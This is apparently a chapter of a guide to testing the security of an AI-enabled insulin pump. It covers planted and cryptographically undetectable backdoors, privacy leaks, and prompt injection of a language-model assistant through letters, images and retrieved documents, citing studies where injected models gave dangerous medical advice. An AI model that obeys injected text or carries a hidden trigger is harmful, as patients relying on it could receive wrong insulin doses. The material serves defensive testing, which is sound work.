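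If the checks catch all 20 planted faults, the earlier formula for clean tests gives 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 14% of such faults. Lowering that limit to below 1% would require them to catch all of 299 planted faults. Planting that many is feasible for the pump's small model but would be very expensive for a large one.

The team should plant several kinds of fault, including altered readings, edited parameters and triggers that work only some of the time, and record which check catches each one. If the hashes catch every edited file and the scan catches nothing, the manufacturer knows that the scan needs improvement. The results apply only to faults like the planted ones. For example, some detectors did badly on weaker backdoors. The team must then destroy the altered copies so that none ends up in a real pump.

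### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors could evade all these scans, at least in theory. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a company that pays an outside supplier to train its model. A dishonest supplier keeps a secret key and returns a model that behaves normally. With the key, the supplier can change the model's output for any input by altering that input slightly. The researchers proved two main results about whether the company could detect the backdoor.

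A supplier can alter any model by adding a hidden check for a valid digital signature concealed in the fine details of the input. If the signature is present, the model's output changes. Testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs have no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof of this assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and it doesn't cover testers who open the model file and study its parameters.

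The other result does cover those testers, even if they also have the training data, but it applies to only two simple types of model. One uses random Fourier features, which pass the inputs through randomly chosen waves, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random neurons. The supplier uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no practical program can solve.

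A verifier can't avoid this second result. If it could quickly prove that the clean models resist small changes, its failure to prove the same for the backdoored models would reveal which ones they are, so it must leave the question undecided for both kinds.

Goldwasser and colleagues go further than their proof when they conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. They leave open whether someone could hide a backdoor undetectably from testers who can inspect the model, if it was trained by popular methods other than those the proof covers.

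The pump's model also leaves little room for a hidden signature. An attacker who can shift 12 whole-number readings by up to 10 mg/dL can encode only about 53 bits. Ordinary digital signatures need hundreds of bits, which would fit easily in a medical scan. A shorter secret pattern wouldn't have the same mathematical guarantee, but random testing would still be very unlikely to find it.

The researchers suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The company could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. This works if the supplier provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the supplier also chooses the method. Adding noise to the inputs can also help if the company knows how large the attacker's changes might be. More simply, the pump's manufacturer could train its small model on its own computers.

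### Testing for leaks

A model can also reveal information about the people whose data trained it. To test for membership inference, testers select patients whose recordings trained the model and similar patients whose recordings did not, then try to tell the two groups apart from the model's outputs. Smith and Ingram explain that the usual clue is that a model is often more confident about examples from its training data.

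Average accuracy is a poor way to report the result. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 training patients and 1,000 other patients. It names 30 people as training patients and is right about 29 of them. If it guesses that everyone else was not in the training data, it is right about 1,028 of the 2,000 people, or 51.4%. This is barely better than tossing a coin, but the attacker has identified 29 people as having diabetes with near certainty. Testers should therefore report how many training patients an attack can identify while making almost no false identifications. A study with only 25 patients, such as *PMB-NN*, is too small to measure this reliably.

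To check for model inversion, testers try to reconstruct training records, then measure how close the reconstructions are to the real records and to records from patients outside the training data. If they are equally close to both, the reconstructions probably show only what a typical episode of low glucose looks like. Smith and Ingram cite an experiment that recovered recognisable faces from a face recognition model, but twelve glucose readings are much harder to connect to a particular person.

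To test for model copying, testers send queries to the model and train a substitute on its answers. They measure how often the two models agree on new recordings and how agreement changes with the number of queries. They also count how many false readings designed using the substitute fool the pump, which matters more for safety.

The pump's criterion already assumes that the attacker knows the model, so a stolen copy shouldn't change whether the pump passes. Copying matters more for a device that runs its model on a cloud server and has passed only tests that limit the attacker's queries. For example, the testers may have allowed 500 queries per attack because the server blocks anyone who sends more in a day. If an attacker can copy the model with 5,000 queries spread over several accounts, they can then search the copy for weaknesses with no limit on queries, so the server's limit no longer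 protects the device.

Other leaks can help an attacker tamper with the device. A leaked signing key would let an attacker sign a malicious update. Leaked overnight recordings of one patient would make it easier to fake readings that look normal for that patient.

Preventing leaks can also make a device less safe. The FDA's draft suggests differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the model, usually by adding noise during training. Like adversarial training, this can reduce accuracy. For the pump, accuracy could drop mainly for patients whose lows follow an unusual pattern, because the model has only a few people to learn that pattern from. Testers should repeat the ordinary tests for missed lows on the more private model and look at each patient's results separately.

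## Testing devices built on language models

The pump's glucose model takes 12 numbers and returns one probability, so nobody can attack it with words. But suppose the manufacturer adds an assistant to the phone app. Patients can ask it questions, show it a letter from their clinic or a photo of a meal, and have it adjust the pump's settings. Its replies come from a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The manufacturer rents this model from an AI company and has never seen its parameters.

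Testers can't list every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 pieces. The testers could limit each shift in a glucose reading to 10 mg/dL, but text has no comparable unit. Adding "not" to a sentence changes very little of the text but reverses its meaning, while a completely rewritten paragraph may mean the same as before. In its discussion paper on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA accepts that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", Digital Health Insights reports.

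The replies also vary, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The assistant might refuse a dangerous request once and grant the same request the next time. Since a reply is prose, someone has to judge whether it is dangerous.

The AI company may also change the model after testing. The manufacturer can't detect this by hashing the model file, because it never receives the file. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate contracts that fix the model's version and require notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. If an update raised the failure rate under attack to 1%, a nightly run of 299 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

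### How hostile text reaches the model

A language model receives the manufacturer's instructions, the patient's question and any attached documents as one long sequence. It is trained to put the manufacturer's instructions first, but nothing strictly separates instructions from data. In prompt injection, the model wrongly follows text or images in its input as if they were instructions.

NIST distinguishes two forms of prompt injection, as the newsletter tairc explains in *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*. In direct injection, the attacker types into the normal user interface. In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read later. Indirect injection is the greater worry for the pump's assistant because the patient may trigger it just by opening a letter.

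The hostile text could arrive in a patient's record, for example in a referral letter or a message from a stranger. It could also be lettering inside a scan, too faint for a clinician to notice. Another route is through the guidelines or hospital documents that many clinical systems search for relevant passages to add to the model's input. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can edit one of those documents may be able to influence the model's answer for every patient whose question retrieves it. Unlike poisoned training text, an edited document leaves the model unchanged.

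### What experiments have found

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four general-purpose models that read both images and text: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Instructions hidden in medical images could make all four models give harmful answers, even when people could not easily see the text. The attackers did not need access to the models' parameters. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to surgery. Two researchers worked on both papers.

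All four models in the oncology study are now several generations old, and none was a finished medical device. An attacker would also need to alter a scan before the model read it. The study is still good evidence that testers should treat an image as a possible source of instructions.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open, reports a controlled simulation of 216 patient conversations, 108 with injected text and 108 without. The simulation used three small commercial models and 12 clinical scenarios. The attacks produced bad advice in 94.4% of cases, and in 91.7% of the most dangerous ones, according to Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*. The dangerous cases included recommending thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to pregnant women.

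*Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* reports that the effect often lasted into later turns of the conversation and that larger flagship models also failed. The flagship tests used attacks on the patient's side of the connection, which assume that the attacker has already tampered with something there, such as the browser. The 94.4% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from a finished device with its own protections, but it does show that a manufacturer can't rely on a rented model alone to protect patients.

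A false statement in hostile text could do as much harm as an instruction, and a filter that looks only for commands would miss it. For example, the text could say that the patient's clinic has doubled their insulin dose. Researchers at Mount Sinai found in 2025 that a single misleading phrase could prompt a confident and entirely wrong answer (*AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*). A larger study in The Lancet Digital Health gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. According to Science-Based Medicine, the models were far more likely to accept false medical information written in a physician's voice.

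### Setting up the test

Testers first list the outcomes that must never happen. For the pump's assistant, these might include raising the threshold τ, increasing insulin without the patient's approval, telling the patient to ignore a low-glucose alarm, and revealing someone else's records. Ordinary code can check for some of these outcomes without anyone interpreting the assistant's reply, for instance by comparing the threshold before and after each attempted attack.

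They then place hostile content in each input channel: typed messages, clinic letters, photographs and retrieved documents. They should write it in the channel's normal style, because a false dose in a convincing discharge letter is a harder test than the same dose in a badly spelled message. They also run each case without the hostile content. If the assistant gives the same dangerous advice in both versions, the cause is an ordinary safety fault rather than the attack.

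*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, gives testers a starting point. It covers direct injection and injection through retrieved documents, and compares defences. It also measures clinical harm, which matters because an assistant can obey an attacker without hurting anyone, for example by ending its reply with a silly phrase. An assistant might also ignore the attacker's command but repeat a false dose written beside it.

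A public benchmark isn't enough, because its questions may have been in the language model's training data. Testers also need to run adaptive attacks on the assistant, as they did on the pump's glucose model.

They should report how often the assistant refuses harmless requests too, since one that refused everything would pass the injection test.

Finally, they repeat every case, starting a new conversation each time so that text from one attempt can't influence the next. If a hostile letter works on one attempt in five, a single try will probably miss it, but ten tries have an 89% chance of catching it.

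### A low rate over many tries

Suppose that hostile letters make the assistant raise the threshold in 1% of attempts. This may sound tolerable, but an attacker can send more than one letter. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

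| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attacker could also spread the attempts across many patients. If 10,000 copies of the app read the same hostile web page, an attack that succeeds 0.01% of the time again has a 63% chance of working on at least one of them.

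The safety criterion should therefore limit the chance that any attempt in a series succeeds, and state how many attempts the series contains. The pump's criterion for false readings allowed a failure rate of 0.1%. For the same limit to hold over a series of 100 attempts on the assistant, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 attempts with no successes.

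That calculation relies on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. Say testers try 100 different hostile letters once each and one works. Every letter might work 1% of the time, or one letter might always work and the rest never. The average is 1% in both cases, but if one letter always works, an attacker can find it by practising on their own phone, then send it to a victim and succeed on the first try.

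Repeating each letter helps to tell these cases apart. Testers should report the success rate for the worst letter as well as the average. They should first run that letter again in new conversations, because the worst result among 100 letters may partly reflect chance.

Independence can fail in other ways. An attacker can learn from each refusal and write a better letter, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Within one conversation, a successful injection may influence every later reply. The formula can also overstate the risk. If the assistant reliably recognises a particular letter as hostile, sending it another 99 times gains the attacker almost nothing.

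A better solution is to design the app so that its safety doesn't depend on a language model refusing 100,000 times in a row. The assistant could be allowed only to suggest a new setting, which the patient would have to confirm on the pump's own screen. Ordinary code would reject any threshold outside a fixed range, and testers could check that code directly. The assistant might still persuade the patient to confirm a bad setting, but the fixed range would limit the harm.

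At least one company appears to have taken a similar approach. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol. However, MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may differ on whether a design like UpDoc's counts as regulated use of generative AI.

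### Checking the automated grader

Code can't determine whether a paragraph of advice would hurt someone, so clinicians have to grade the replies. They should use a harm scale that the testers set in advance, without knowing which replies followed an attack. At one minute each, 300,000 replies would take one clinician 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Testers therefore often use another language model to grade the replies and have clinicians check a sample of its grades.

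Suppose that the grader labels 40 of 10,000 replies as harmful, and clinicians agree about 30 of them. The clinicians also need to check replies that the grader labeled safe. If they check 500 of these at random and find one harmful reply, the other 9,460 probably contain about 19 more. The true total is then about 50, and the grader has caught only 60% of them. This estimate is rough, because finding one harmful reply in 500 is consistent with anything from one to about 110 missed in total.

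Testers should report what share of the harmful replies the grader catches and how often it flags safe ones, because its overall agreement with the clinicians can be high even if it misses every harmful reply. If 50 of the 10,000 replies are harmful, a grader that labels every reply safe still agrees with the clinicians 99.5% of the time.

The grader is also a language model, so hostile text can mislead it too. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the grader the reply without the hostile document, but the reply may quote that document. The clinicians' sample should therefore include some replies that do.

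Sampling also limits what a test can show about advice. If clinicians check 500 replies that the grader passed and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.6% of such replies are harmful. That bound is 600 times the limit of one in 100,000. The evaluator should therefore reserve the strictest limits for outcomes that code can check and expect much less certainty about written advice.

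### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 contains 26 questions for the public. The paper isn't guidance, so a manufacturer that added the assistant in December 2026 would still have to follow the existing rules.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. By the second measure, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

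The pump's assistant would rank as high-risk even if it only gave advice. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists how to adjust background insulin as an example of high-risk information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the ranking. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients should rank higher, because patients may be less able to spot errors.

To evaluate these devices, the FDA borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. The manufacturer would first run benchmark tests on the finished device, not just the underlying model, and then confirm the results under realistic clinical conditions. It could test the device on past patients' data, run it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a full clinical study. The FDA would match the amount of evidence to the risk.

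The paper addresses deliberate attack only as a small part of the benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests could cover. One, on whether a device stays within its intended role, includes prompt injection, other hostile prompts and emotional manipulation. Excessive refusal also counts as a failure. Another element covers repeated runs and reworded inputs. The FDA also expects graders to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer, including when the grader is a language model.

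Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would set its own pass mark in advance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how manufacturers should develop the design requirements behind such a pass mark, which arguably should come before risk and testing methods. For injection tests, this leaves open how many attempts to make and what success rate a manufacturer may accept.

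The public sent more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective rules for placing a device on them. It also wants to replace broad tests of "competency" with tests of specific tasks. Groups representing healthcare providers want developers held responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

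The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to manufacturers, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen, because the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices and has been reluctant to accept them.

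The argument for monitoring is much stronger for gradual decline than for deliberate attack. Among other methods, the FDA suggests having clinicians review a sample of real conversations. If an attack has affected ten out of a million conversations and clinicians review a random 1,000, they have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten. For the pump's assistant, checking every requested setting change before the pump acts on it would be far more effective.

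## Attacking the whole device and measuring its recovery

Ordinary code that checks the assistant's requests protects the patient even when the language model fails. The parts around the pump's glucose model matter just as much, so testers have to attack the whole device and measure how much harm it does before it recovers.

### Sound models and weak models

Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, tested an attack that altered the readings from a commercial glucose sensor. They placed the sensor in a stream of sugar solution and sent its readings to OpenAPS, an open-source program that calculates insulin doses with fixed equations. A phone app they had written then replaced the readings with higher ones. OpenAPS made no mistake. It recommended more insulin, which would have been correct if the readings had been true. Sensors usually shut down when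 their readings look anomalous or change too quickly, but this one kept working.

OpenAPS doesn't use machine learning, but a learned model would receive the same false readings. Bad data is also common without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues cite a study in which over 80% of adverse event reports for ML-enabled devices involved problems acquiring data.

GlucOS showed that a device can limit what a malicious model does. The fictional pump's model can only suspend insulin, so corrupting it can't make the pump deliver an overdose. If an attacker corrupts the model so that it never suspends insulin, the patient has an ordinary pump with no warning of low blood sugar, which is dangerous for someone who relies on the warning.

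Tampered pump software could order an overdose, which is why the separate cap on insulin matters. If the programmed rate is 1 unit an hour and the cap is 4 units in any three hours, the patient gets at most 1 unit more than programmed in that time, however much the software orders. Testers have to confirm that the cap still works when they control everything else in the device.

### Fuzz testing

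To fuzz the pump, testers send its radio receiver huge numbers of messages that are too long, cut short, repeated or out of order. They watch the motor as well as the software, because a crash that stops insulin has very different consequences from one that leaves it running. They should also fuzz the preprocessing code. For example, if a repeated message made the pump count one reading twice, falling glucose could look steadier than it is.

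A fuzz test may find nothing because the testers used the wrong tool. *Stop Starving or Stuffing Me* (2026) compares ways of feeding inputs to firmware, the software built into a device. One fuzzer never found a certain memory error in the firmware of an industrial heat press. After the researchers changed the timing of the inputs, the same fuzzer found the error in under ten minutes. Badly timed inputs can make firmware clear its memory buffer before the buffer can overflow.

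Testing only the code that handles network messages can miss bugs elsewhere in the device's software. *Protocol-Aware Firmware Rehosting for Effective Fuzzing of Embedded Network Stacks* (2025) reports five previously unknown bugs. One was outside that code and appeared only after the device had received a valid message.

The pump's testers should therefore report which tools they used, how long they ran them and how much of the code the inputs reached. They can also check the fuzzer by planting known bugs in a test copy of the firmware, as with the planted backdoors.

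### Penetration testing

The FDA wants a penetration test report to cover:

- the testers' independence and technical expertise
- the scope of the test
- its duration
- the methods
- the results, findings and observations

Each item affects how much evidence a clean result provides. If the testers had no permission to attack the update server, their results don't cover tampered updates. Finding nothing in two days is weaker evidence than finding nothing in the four weeks in the pump's criterion for forged messages. The testers may work for the manufacturer, but the FDA says some cases may need an outside team.

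If the manufacturer postpones a fix, the FDA wants to know when it will be released, whether pumps sold in the meantime will get it, and how long it will take to reach them.

*How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) points out that penetration tests are usually one-off exercises that depend heavily on the testers' skill, so their results don't support statistical conclusions. The paper distinguishes penetration testing, which looks broadly for weaknesses, from red teaming, which gives the attackers a specific goal. The insulin pump needs both. A broad search might produce a list of 20 flaws without showing whether any could hurt someone. A red team would try to keep insulin flowing while the patient's blood sugar is low, without setting off an alarm.

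### Fault injection

Some attackers will get in despite all this testing. In fault injection, testers directly create the effects of a break-in. They might force the model's output to 1% for an hour while simulated glucose falls, then check whether any other part of the pump responds. The National Academies recommend a similar test for backdoors, in which testers deliberately make the model fail and check that the system monitoring it detects the failure.

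In the largest such experiment on insulin delivery, *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) connected two insulin controllers to simulators of 20 patients and injected faults into the controllers' glucose values and insulin commands. They varied the fault, when it started, how long it lasted and the patient's initial glucose. This produced 17,640 simulated nights of 12.5 hours each. On 6,545 of them, glucose rose above 180 mg/dL or fell below 70.

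The researchers then reran those nights with different safety systems that could override the controller. Their own system, KnowSafe, combines learned predictions with medical rules. It kept glucose within limits on 92.8% of the nights, compared with 50.9% for a system that used only rules. It also prevented every fall below 54 mg/dL, while the rule-based system allowed 370.

Testers also need to run a safeguard when nothing is wrong, because it can create hazards. One competing system, adapted from a method for unmanned vehicles, successfully handled 85.4% of the dangerous nights, or about 5,600. But of the 11,095 nights that would have been harmless, it intervened on 96.9% and made 21.3%, or about 2,400, dangerous. If only one night in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest resembled the harmless ones in the experiment, this system would cause about 250 hazards for each one it prevented. KnowSafe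 intervened on 5.4% of the harmless nights and made none of them dangerous.

KnowSafe's results depend on generous assumptions. Zhou and colleagues assumed that nobody could tamper with the safety system and that it received accurate glucose readings, and they trained and tested it on the same types of fault. When they also attacked the sensor and made the system reconstruct the missing readings, its success rate fell only to 88.7%. However, the share of nights with low glucose, which matters more for the pump, rose from 0.7% to 3.5%.

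### Real hardware and a simulated patient

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real parts of a device to a simulation of the world around it. For a car, the real braking computer might receive images of a simulated road, and its commands would slow a simulated car. This lets testers crash the simulated car, or give a simulated patient severely low blood sugar, without hurting anyone.

Bird and colleagues built such a rig for insulin delivery. A simulated patient's glucose changes every minute, and two pumps mix sugar and salt solutions to match it. A real sensor measures the mixture and sends its readings by phone to the dosing software. The software sends a dose to the simulated patient, whose glucose responds, and the cycle repeats.

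Over three normal runs, the sensor's readings differed from the simulated patient's glucose by an average of 3.6%. Under attack, the difference was 18.8%. All these runs used the same simulated adult and the same meal, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it would succeed. The insulin pump was also simulated, so the experiment couldn't reveal a fault in the pump's motor or radio.

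Testers also have to allow for delays in the rig. The sensor took about 2.4 minutes to respond after the software requested a new glucose level. When testers measure how quickly a device detects an attack, that delay could make a good detector look too slow.

### How quickly the pump must respond

To assess resilience, testers need to measure how long the device takes to detect an attack, how long it takes to reach a safe state, how much of its function it keeps in the meantime, how long it takes to restore normal operation, and how much harm accumulates.

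Suppose the pump should suspend insulin now, and doing so would keep the patient's glucose from falling below 80 mg/dL. At this moment false readings begin, so the pump keeps delivering 1 unit an hour. If it takes 15 minutes to reach the safe state, it delivers

1 × 15/60 = 0.25 units

that it should have withheld. For a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, the further fall is

0.25 × 50 = 12.5 mg/dL

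The lowest glucose is then 67.5 instead of 80, which counts as a low. With *r* for the delivery rate in units per hour, *s* for the fall per unit and *m* for the margin above 70, the time limit in hours is

*T* ≤ *m* / (*r* × *s*)

Here, *T* is 10 / (1 × 50) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. If the pump needs 2 minutes to stop the motor and confirm that it has stopped, 10 minutes remain for detection. The false readings arrive at 0, 5 and 10 minutes, so the detector has to decide by the third reading. For a patient whose glucose falls by 100 mg/dL per unit, *T* is only 6 minutes, which leaves time for one reading. The manufacturer therefore has to set the limit for the most sensitive patients.

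*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes a related measure, the time a system can be under attack before it breaks a safety limit. This can be misleading for insulin, because a dose takes hours to act. When the patient's glucose drops below 70 mg/dL, the insulin that caused the drop may have been in the body for an hour or more. Delivery therefore has to stop well before glucose reaches that limit. The test also has to continue after the pump reaches its safe state, until simulated glucose stops falling.

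### False alarms and safe states

A detector that must decide quickly has less evidence and will probably raise more false alarms. If it wrongly flags one reading in 1,000, a pump that takes 288 readings a day will have about two false alarms a week. If each false alarm stops insulin for two hours, the patient misses 2 units each time, enough to leave glucose up to 100 mg/dL higher than it would have been.

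The safe state therefore needs a time limit too. If glucose is 130 mg/dL when a false alarm stops the insulin, it can rise by 50 mg/dL before passing 180. By the same arithmetic, a pump that was delivering 1 unit an hour has about an hour to resume delivery.

Withholding insulin because of a wrong glucose reading can kill a patient. Bird and colleagues mention a recent recall of glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings and left patients with high glucose for days. Reports linked the sensors to 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. A production fault caused the false readings, but an attacker who made readings falsely low could have the same effect.

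The pump could switch to half its programmed rate instead of stopping. Both dangers would then develop more slowly, but neither would disappear. Whichever safe state the manufacturer chooses, testers should measure how long patients can tolerate it, starting from both low and high glucose.

### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers often draw resilience as a curve of how well a system functions over time. The curve drops when an attack succeeds and rises as the system recovers. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) defines resilience as the average height of this curve over a mission:

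*R* = (1/*T*) ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*

Here *T* is the length of the mission and *F*(*t*) is the level of function at time *t*. Some researchers instead divide the area under the curve by that for a mission without an attack.

The following example compares two pumps over four hours. Function counts as 1 when a pump works normally, 0.5 when it has suspended insulin and 0 when it is following false readings.

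| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the attack | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Stops following false readings | 12 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Function after that | 0.5 for two hours | Normal at once |
| Fully restored | 132 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average function over four hours | 70% | 70% |
| Insulin it should have withheld | 0.2 units | 1.2 units |
| Further fall in glucose | 10 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |

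Pump B could kill the patient, even though the pumps' averages are equal and pump B recovers sooner. If the patient's lowest glucose would otherwise have been 80 mg/dL, pump A lowers it to 70 and pump B to 20. Over 24 hours, both pumps would score 95%, because a longer test contains more normal operation.

*Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) similarly criticizes measures based on area for revealing little about the underlying processes. Combining several scores can hide even more. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023), which describes a vehicle testbed, combines scores for different goals by taking the square root of the average of their squares. A pump that scored 1 for keeping records and 0 for preventing lows would get 0.71.

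The curve still shows when a device fails and recovers, if it measures the right function. Ligo and colleagues describe a military simulation in which an attack halved a system's performance with no significant effect on the mission. Conversely, the pump's radio, processor and motor could all work perfectly while it delivers insulin to someone whose blood sugar is about to fall too low.

Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (October 2026) also separate technical damage from harm to patients in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*. They simulated attacks spreading through 100 connected healthcare technologies and varied how much clinical procedures depended on the technologies, from 0 to 1. Raising this dependence from 0.2 to 1 increased their index of clinical impact from 1.021 to 7.567, while technical exposure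 to the attack stayed the same.

Most of that increase comes from the formula, which multiplies each disruption by the level of dependency, so raising dependency from 0.2 to 1 raises the index fivefold even if nothing else changes. The researchers, most of whom work for the company MediTechSafe, say they did not calibrate the model against real incidents. The result is a good reason to measure harm separately, but it is not an estimate of how much harm an attack would do.

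In the simulation, delaying the isolation of compromised equipment by two rounds of the attack raised the clinical impact by 24%. But the model did not include the danger of disconnecting equipment that a patient is using, which is the same problem as suspending insulin for too long.

### Testing the FDA's recovery controls

Appendix 1 of the FDA's 2026 guidance recommends features that help a device detect attacks, keep working and recover. The FDA calls resilience a safety margin against vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Each recommendation suggests a test for the pump:

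| What the FDA recommends | A test for the pump |
|---|---|
| Protect critical functions even if part of the device is compromised | Take control of the main software and check that the insulin cap still works |
| State how well each part can work alone when communication fails, including for long periods | Block the radio for ten minutes, an hour and a whole night |
| Withstand denial of service, network outages and delays | Flood the radio link while simulated glucose is falling |
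| Let an authorised user restore a trusted configuration | Alter the threshold τ, restore the settings and check them against the approved version |
| Detect and log security events, and notify the user of abnormal behaviour | Send an update with an invalid signature and check the log and the warning |
| Plan for updates that fail partway | Cut the connection at several points during an update |

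An insulin pump that restores an old version of its software may bring back a flaw that a later update fixed, so the FDA advises against downgrades unless they are absolutely necessary for safety. Testers should therefore attack the restored pump again. The FDA also wants manufacturers to weigh benefits and risks before letting a security event change how a device works. A single failed login attempt, for example, would be a poor reason for the pump to stop delivering insulin.

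### What the simulated patient leaves out

*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes the limits of its own simulations. One replays real patients' data and assumes that insulin's effect is proportional to the dose. It can't reliably predict how the body responds to severely low blood sugar, for instance by releasing more glucose, and it doesn't simulate catastrophic failures of the dosing software. Another leaves out illness and hydration.

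The simulators are therefore weakest in the extreme conditions that a successful attack could create. Leaving out the body's defences against low blood glucose may make a simulated low more severe than a real one, while leaving out exercise could make it milder. Zhou and colleagues simulated nights without meals or exercise. They also checked their glucose predictions against real patients' data, but those records contain few dangerous events.

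Researchers can't ethically settle the question by giving volunteers severely low blood sugar. A manufacturer can only check the simulator where real data exists, vary the uncertain assumptions, and require the pump to pass with a margin. If the calculated limit is 12 minutes for the most sensitive patients, a pump that takes 11 minutes to recover doesn't leave enough margin.

### Whether people notice

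Clinicians can miss a dangerous error, although manufacturers may argue that a patient or clinician would catch it. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 intensive care nurses in a simulated ward. The monitors falsely showed dangerously low blood pressure in one patient after another, while the patients, played by actors, seemed well. No nurse rejected the readings for the first three patients, a period of about four minutes. By the end, when all six monitors were sounding alarms, 12 of the 20 nurses had stopped trusting them. Four of the others kept giving harmful treatment.

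With only 20 nurses, the true proportion who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The experiment also made the attack easier to notice than it might be in reality. A colleague who knew about the attack gave hints to all but one of the nurses, and a sudden crisis in six patients who look well is strange. An attack on the pump would more likely affect one patient and show a normal reading.

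Warning people about an attack may not be enough for them to detect it. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes software that adds or removes cancers in CT scans. Even when radiologists knew about the attack, their accuracy was 61% at detecting added cancers and 39% at detecting removed ones, and they raised many false alarms.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A tampered model could produce the same kind of error, although the study didn't involve an attack.

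People may also fail to learn from bad results that a device is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see how the patients responded, but struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Someone whose pump repeatedly gives bad results might likewise blame food or exercise. Their doctor may not suspect an attack either. *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies* reports that practitioners have no training in recognising harm from hacked devices.

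People do better with an independent source of information. Five of the nurses measured blood pressure by hand, and four of them then rejected the monitors. Five nurses are too few to prove that the measurement made the difference. The equivalent for the pump is a finger-prick glucose test with a separate meter, which an attacker would also have to falsify.

A sleeping patient won't do a finger-prick test unless something wakes them. The pump could sound an alarm to prompt one whenever its sensor readings seem unreliable. The manufacturer could test this overnight with volunteers by triggering the alarm while their glucose is normal. If only 14 out of 20 wake up and do the finger-prick test within the time limit, the evaluator can't count on the patient to stop the attack.

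## Deciding whether the device passes and when to test again

The evaluator now has different kinds of results for the pump: a failure rate, a penetration test report, several response times, and an alarm that wakes 14 out of 20 people. Averaging them would mislead, because an attacker will go for the weakest part of the pump.

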